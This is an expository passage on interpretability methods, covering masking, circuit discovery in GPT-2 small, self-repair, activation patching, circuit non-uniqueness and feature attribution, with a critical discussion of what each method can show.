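Fong and colleagues masked a network's internal channels in the paper that introduced extremal perturbations. Each layer of an image classifier produces a stack of channels, and each channel is a small grid that records how strongly a learned pattern occurs at each position. They used a 528-channel layer of GoogLeNet. The layer's output for the photograph x₀ is h(x₀), and g is the rest of the network, so f(x₀) = g(h(x₀)). The mask m has one value per channel, and a value of 0 switches the channel off.

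For each number of channels a, the search looks for the mask mₐ that gives the highest score g(m·h(x₀)). The answer is the smallest number that preserves the original score:

a* = min{a : g(mₐ·h(x₀)) ≥ f(x₀)}.

In one example a* was 25, less than 5% of the channels. The sizes tested included 20 and 25 but nothing in between, so the true minimum could be slightly lower. This is still the preservation game, so the other 503 channels may also have contributed to the original score.

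However, an internal mask has one advantage, which is that the earlier layers process the complete photograph, so every channel that stays on keeps its original value. Suppose we mask the last step of the cat networks, where B's contribution (the face) and the A-and-C branch (the ears and tail) are combined. In Network 2 the branch was off and stays off, so only B's contribution can preserve "cat". In Network 3 only the branch can, and in Network 1 either can. The masks now distinguish all three networks, although a minimal mask for Network 1 would still show only one of the two routes.

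The advantage depends on where we place the mask, because later parts of the network can still react to it, though earlier parts can't. If we mask the detectors for the three patches instead, switching off B's detector turns on Network 2's branch, and the three networks respond identically again.

### Twenty-six heads that choose a name

Much of this work now concerns language models, which predict the next word of a text. Researchers look for a circuit, a small set of internal parts that can perform a task when the other parts are switched off. A circuit is like a preservation mask over the network's parts, but it usually has to work for many similar inputs instead of one.

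The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, predicts the next word of sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct word here is "Mary", the name that is not repeated. This task is called indirect object identification. They measured performance as the model's raw score for the correct name minus its raw score for the other name. This difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time.

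GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which move information between words. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that roughly follows three steps. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from "John", and three "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. They switched a head off by replacing its output with its average output over sentences with three different names. This keeps information about grammar but removes which name is repeated.

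Let F(C) be the average score when only circuit C works normally, and F(M) the average for the whole model. They set three criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small, so the circuit performs about as well as the model.
- **Completeness:** |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small for every set K of heads in the circuit, so the circuit and the model also respond alike to damage.
- **Minimality:** for every head v in the circuit, there is a set K of other heads in it such that |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| is large. Every head therefore matters in at least one situation.

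"Faithfulness" here means only that the circuit is approximately sufficient, which is much weaker than Jacovi and Goldberg's meaning. Completeness is meant to catch what faithfulness misses. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits that can each do the task. One of them alone is faithful, but if we switch it off, the model can still do the task and the circuit can't. Only the two together are complete. They are also minimal by this definition, because each matters once the other is removed.

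The circuit's faithfulness gap was 0.46, so it reached 87% of the model's score. Every head passed the minimality test, though some changed the score by only about 1% of the model's total. The completeness gap was small for random sets of heads and for whole groups with the same function, but a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's score.

A smaller circuit had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, although it left out heads that matter when others fail. Researchers who judged the circuits by sufficiency alone would have preferred the smaller one, even though it was less complete.

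Wang and colleagues also tested their account on new sentences. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, it should make mistakes when both names are repeated. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When "John" appeared a third time instead, the share was only 0.4%. This is good evidence that the model relies on repetition, because it tests a prediction on inputs they had not used to find the circuit. They admit that someone could have thought of the test without knowing the circuit.

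### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues switched off all three name mover heads, the score fell by only 5% because other heads started copying the name instead. The researchers included eight of these backup heads in the circuit, even though the backups do not normally copy the name.

The completeness criterion favors including the backups, because a circuit without them would respond to damage differently from the full model. A complete circuit can therefore include parts the model did not rely on for the original sentence. Applied to the detectors in Network 2, the same criterion would require all three, although only B caused the answer.

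Their first experiment had avoided the problem with path patching, which changes what one head sends directly to the output while preventing the other heads from reacting. The backups stay at their actual values, as in Halpern's test for causes. This explains why the name movers looked important in that experiment but dispensable when they were switched off.

*The Hydra Effect*, a study of larger language models, found similar behaviour when whole attention layers were removed, but Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, examined single heads on ordinary text. They compared a head's direct effect, meaning how much its own output adds to the raw score of the correct next word, with the change after replacing that output. The difference is

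self-repair = change in the raw score − change in the head's direct effect.

For example, if a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied widely. For some words the rest of the model hardly compensated for the missing head, and for others it overcompensated, so removing the head raised the score. We therefore can't correct for self-repair by multiplying every result by the same number.

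Not all self-repair comes from a backup. These models divide their internal state by a measure of its size before they calculate the output. Removing a head often makes the state smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. If the divisor is S before the removal and S′ after it, and nothing else reacts, then

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

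Suppose the original score is 15, the head adds 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, which is less than half of what the head added, even though no other head has compensated. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for about 30% of self-repair. A small drop in the score is therefore weak evidence that the model has a second source for the same information.

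### Restoring a part and corrupting a part

Researchers often replace the output of an internal part with its output on a different input, which is called activation patching. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". We also run it on "The Louvre is in", the corrupted input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions:

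- **Denoising** puts a part's output from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run. If the answer becomes "Rome", the part is sufficient to restore it.
- **Noising** puts a part's output from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run. If the answer is no longer "Rome", the part is necessary to maintain it.

Denoising resembles the preservation game and noising the deletion game. They give different results when two parts, P and Q, work together or can replace each other:

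| How the answer depends on P and Q | Denoising P alone | Noising P alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | No effect | Answer lost |
| Either is enough | Answer restored | No effect |

Noising one part therefore misses overdetermination, because the other part preserves the answer. Self-repair can also hide a part's importance, but Heimersheim and Nanda note that repair is usually incomplete, so noising an important part often still has a visible effect.

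Denoising can lead to the opposite mistake, crediting a backup that was inactive. Suppose the corrupted input for Network 2 is a photograph without any of the three patches. If we restore the detectors for A and C, the branch turns on and the answer becomes "cat". In the original run, detecting B had kept the branch off, so A and C did not affect the answer.

Denoising also favours parts near the output. In another example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a head copies information about the word "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Restoring only the neuron brings back the prediction, because its output already contains the result of the earlier steps. Restoring only the head does not, even though noising shows that the original prediction needed both.

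*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that researchers often call a part "the mechanism" when patching it changes the output, although patching other parts might have done the same. It recommends testing in both directions, denoising and noising. This helps, but if later parts can react, neither test shows that B was the only cause in Network 2. Denoising credits A and C, and noising B alone has no effect.

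### The circuit depends on how we switch parts off

Masking parts inside a network also requires something to replace them. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices researchers make when testing a circuit, including the replacement value and whether to switch off whole heads or only the connections between them. They retested the name circuit, which originally achieved 87% of the model's score. Other reasonable combinations of choices gave values above 100% or below 0%. Results also varied greatly between sentences, so the average can be near 100% even if the circuit does much worse or much better than the model on many of them.

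Different replacements can test for different things. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer built to run a known program, which calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries each character's position, which is the same for every input. Replacing its signal with zeros removes this information and breaks the program, so the connection belongs in the circuit, but replacing it with the signal from another input changes nothing, so the circuit can leave it out. When they used the same kind of replacement to define the correct circuit and to search for it, three search methods recovered it perfectly.

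Each circuit is correct for a different question. The program uses the positions in every calculation, but they don't explain why two inputs give different results. To say what evidence a network uses, we have to decide whether to count information that is the same for every input.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found a similar case in a trained language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the model's preference for the correct option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons had nearly the same values for every question, so replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect, even though the zeroing result made them seem important for knowing capitals.

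The model's preference depended on these neurons, but there is no sign that they carried information about the particular city. Researchers found this by swapping in values from similar questions, and could not have found it by comparing the neurons with random ones. This swap is an easy control to add to other experiments.

### Many circuits for one task

Even with a fixed replacement, a circuit may be only one of many that work. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits in GPT-2 for the same name task. After finding one set of connections that worked with all the others set to zero, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of about 32,500, and both gave the correct answer every time. They shared only 96 connections. (Random sets of these sizes would share about 46.)

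Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms coexist when the model is working normally, rather than some being backups that take over only after damage. Their results show that many different sets of parts are sufficient, so finding one such set does not identify the only mechanism. The results are weaker evidence that the model uses all of these sets.

Removing the first set leaves 93% of the second intact, yet accuracy drops to 46.2%, about the same as guessing between two names. If the two sets produced the answer independently, the second should have kept accuracy high. Either the few shared connections are crucial, or the second set works only when most of the model is switched off. Fine-grained pixel masks raise the same doubt, so it would help to know whether the same search can find circuits that reliably output the wrong name.

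*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found the same lack of uniqueness in networks small enough to study exhaustively. Several circuits reproduced a network's outputs without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) discusses a study of Llama-2 7B in which several circuits wrote the answer at the same time. This is better evidence that a network uses several routes at once, and it is closer to the overdetermination for which Mueller had no confirmed example in a large language model.

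Circuits can change substantially when researchers swap the examples for equivalent ones, so *Certified Circuits* (2026) develops stability guarantees. But a search that returns the same sufficient circuit every time could still miss another. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also found that circuits produced by different analytic choices were not functionally interchangeable.

Yavuz asked three small language models questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", whose correct answer is "Scar". Yavuz then replaced the values of 12 selected neurons with those from a question whose answer is "Simba", the intermediate answer. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing random neurons never did. To look for alternative sets within the group, Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Between one and eight neurons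 were enough to change the model's preference.

In 17 of those 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This is closer to the opposite of redundancy, because if one subset had been a backup for the other, the answer should have stayed the same when only one was changed. A simpler explanation is that many neurons contributed and the model was so close to switching answers that changing a few of them was enough. Separate subsets were indeed more common when the model was less confident, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results. The patches also typically raised the intermediate answer's score about as much as they lowered the correct answer's, so some of the effect came from new information rather than from removing support for "Scar".

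### Do learned features make better parts?

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers use sparse autoencoders. These networks learn to rewrite an internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People can often recognise what a feature responds to, but this doesn't show that the model uses the feature.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this with GPT-2 small and film reviews. They trained small classifiers to predict from GPT-2's internal features whether a sentence was positive, and used SHAP and two gradient methods to rate each feature's importance. They then steered GPT-2 by increasing each of 116 features, and measured the change in the probability of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

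The importance ratings correlated at only about 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of these changes. Their correlations with the direction of the change were close to zero or slightly negative, and none was statistically significant. The methods agreed much better with each other, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, so agreement between explanation methods is poor evidence that they are right about the model.

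However, the ratings explain the added classifiers, while steering tests GPT-2, so a rating could be correct about how a classifier uses a feature and still fail to predict how GPT-2 uses it. The average ratings could also hardly have predicted the direction of the effect. For the linear classifier, a feature's average rating is its weight times the difference between its average values in two random samples of reviews, and the sign of that difference is mostly chance. Ratings for individual sentences avoid this problem, but they correlated only weakly (0.14 and 0.09) with the direction of the effects of removing active features.

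Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause, the ratings identified the affected features fairly well, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the word that carried the sentiment, the score was 0.52. They suggest that a deletion causes small changes in many features, which would make its effect harder to trace.

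### A description can identify a state and still be false

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders describe internal states in ordinary English. One network turns a state h into text, and another turns the text back into a state ĥ. Both networks are trained to make ‖h − ĥ‖² small. The reconstructed states capture about 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the text is enough to identify the state. Suppose a description links a state to words such as "sorry" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to reconstruct the state, we could delete the second part, or replace it with a false claim about the state's purpose, without making the reconstruction worse.

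In practice, a false claim may change the reconstruction, but the score then depends on how much the reconstruction changes, not on whether the claim is true. Anthropic's researchers found that removing true claims from descriptions usually harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but they tested only claims about the input text, not claims about what the model was doing with it. Šekrst and Geld have no measurements of how often claims about the model's processing are false, so their argument shows that the score can't establish whether these claims are true, not that most of them are wrong.

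They recommend checking such claims by intervention. In one experiment they discuss, Claude Haiku 3.5 was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An internal feature seemed to represent Texas, and when researchers replaced it with one for California, the answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". This supports the claim about the feature's role because a wrong claim would probably have predicted the wrong answer. But the result of an intervention can fit several descriptions of what was changed. If changing an internal state makes a model behave as though it is being tested, that state might represent a belief about being tested or just the artificial style of the prompt.

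### From internal parts to evidence in the input

To learn which evidence a model uses, we need to know what information its heads carry as well as which heads it uses. Wang and colleagues tested whether the heads that detect the repeated "John" pass on the name itself or the position where it first appeared. When they replaced these heads' outputs with those from sentences where only the position information differed, the score fell almost as much as when they disrupted the heads that steer attention away from "John". Using sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect.

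So these heads mainly passed on the position of the repeated name. A mask over the sentence could mark both occurrences of "John" but not show whether the network used the name or its position. In this case, an internal experiment gets closer than an input mask can to the evidence the network uses.

It worked because the researchers could vary one kind of information at a time in simple, artificial sentences and follow its effect through particular heads. A search for the smallest working circuit does not do this. Like a preservation mask, it can leave out a route the model used or include one that works only when the others are turned off.
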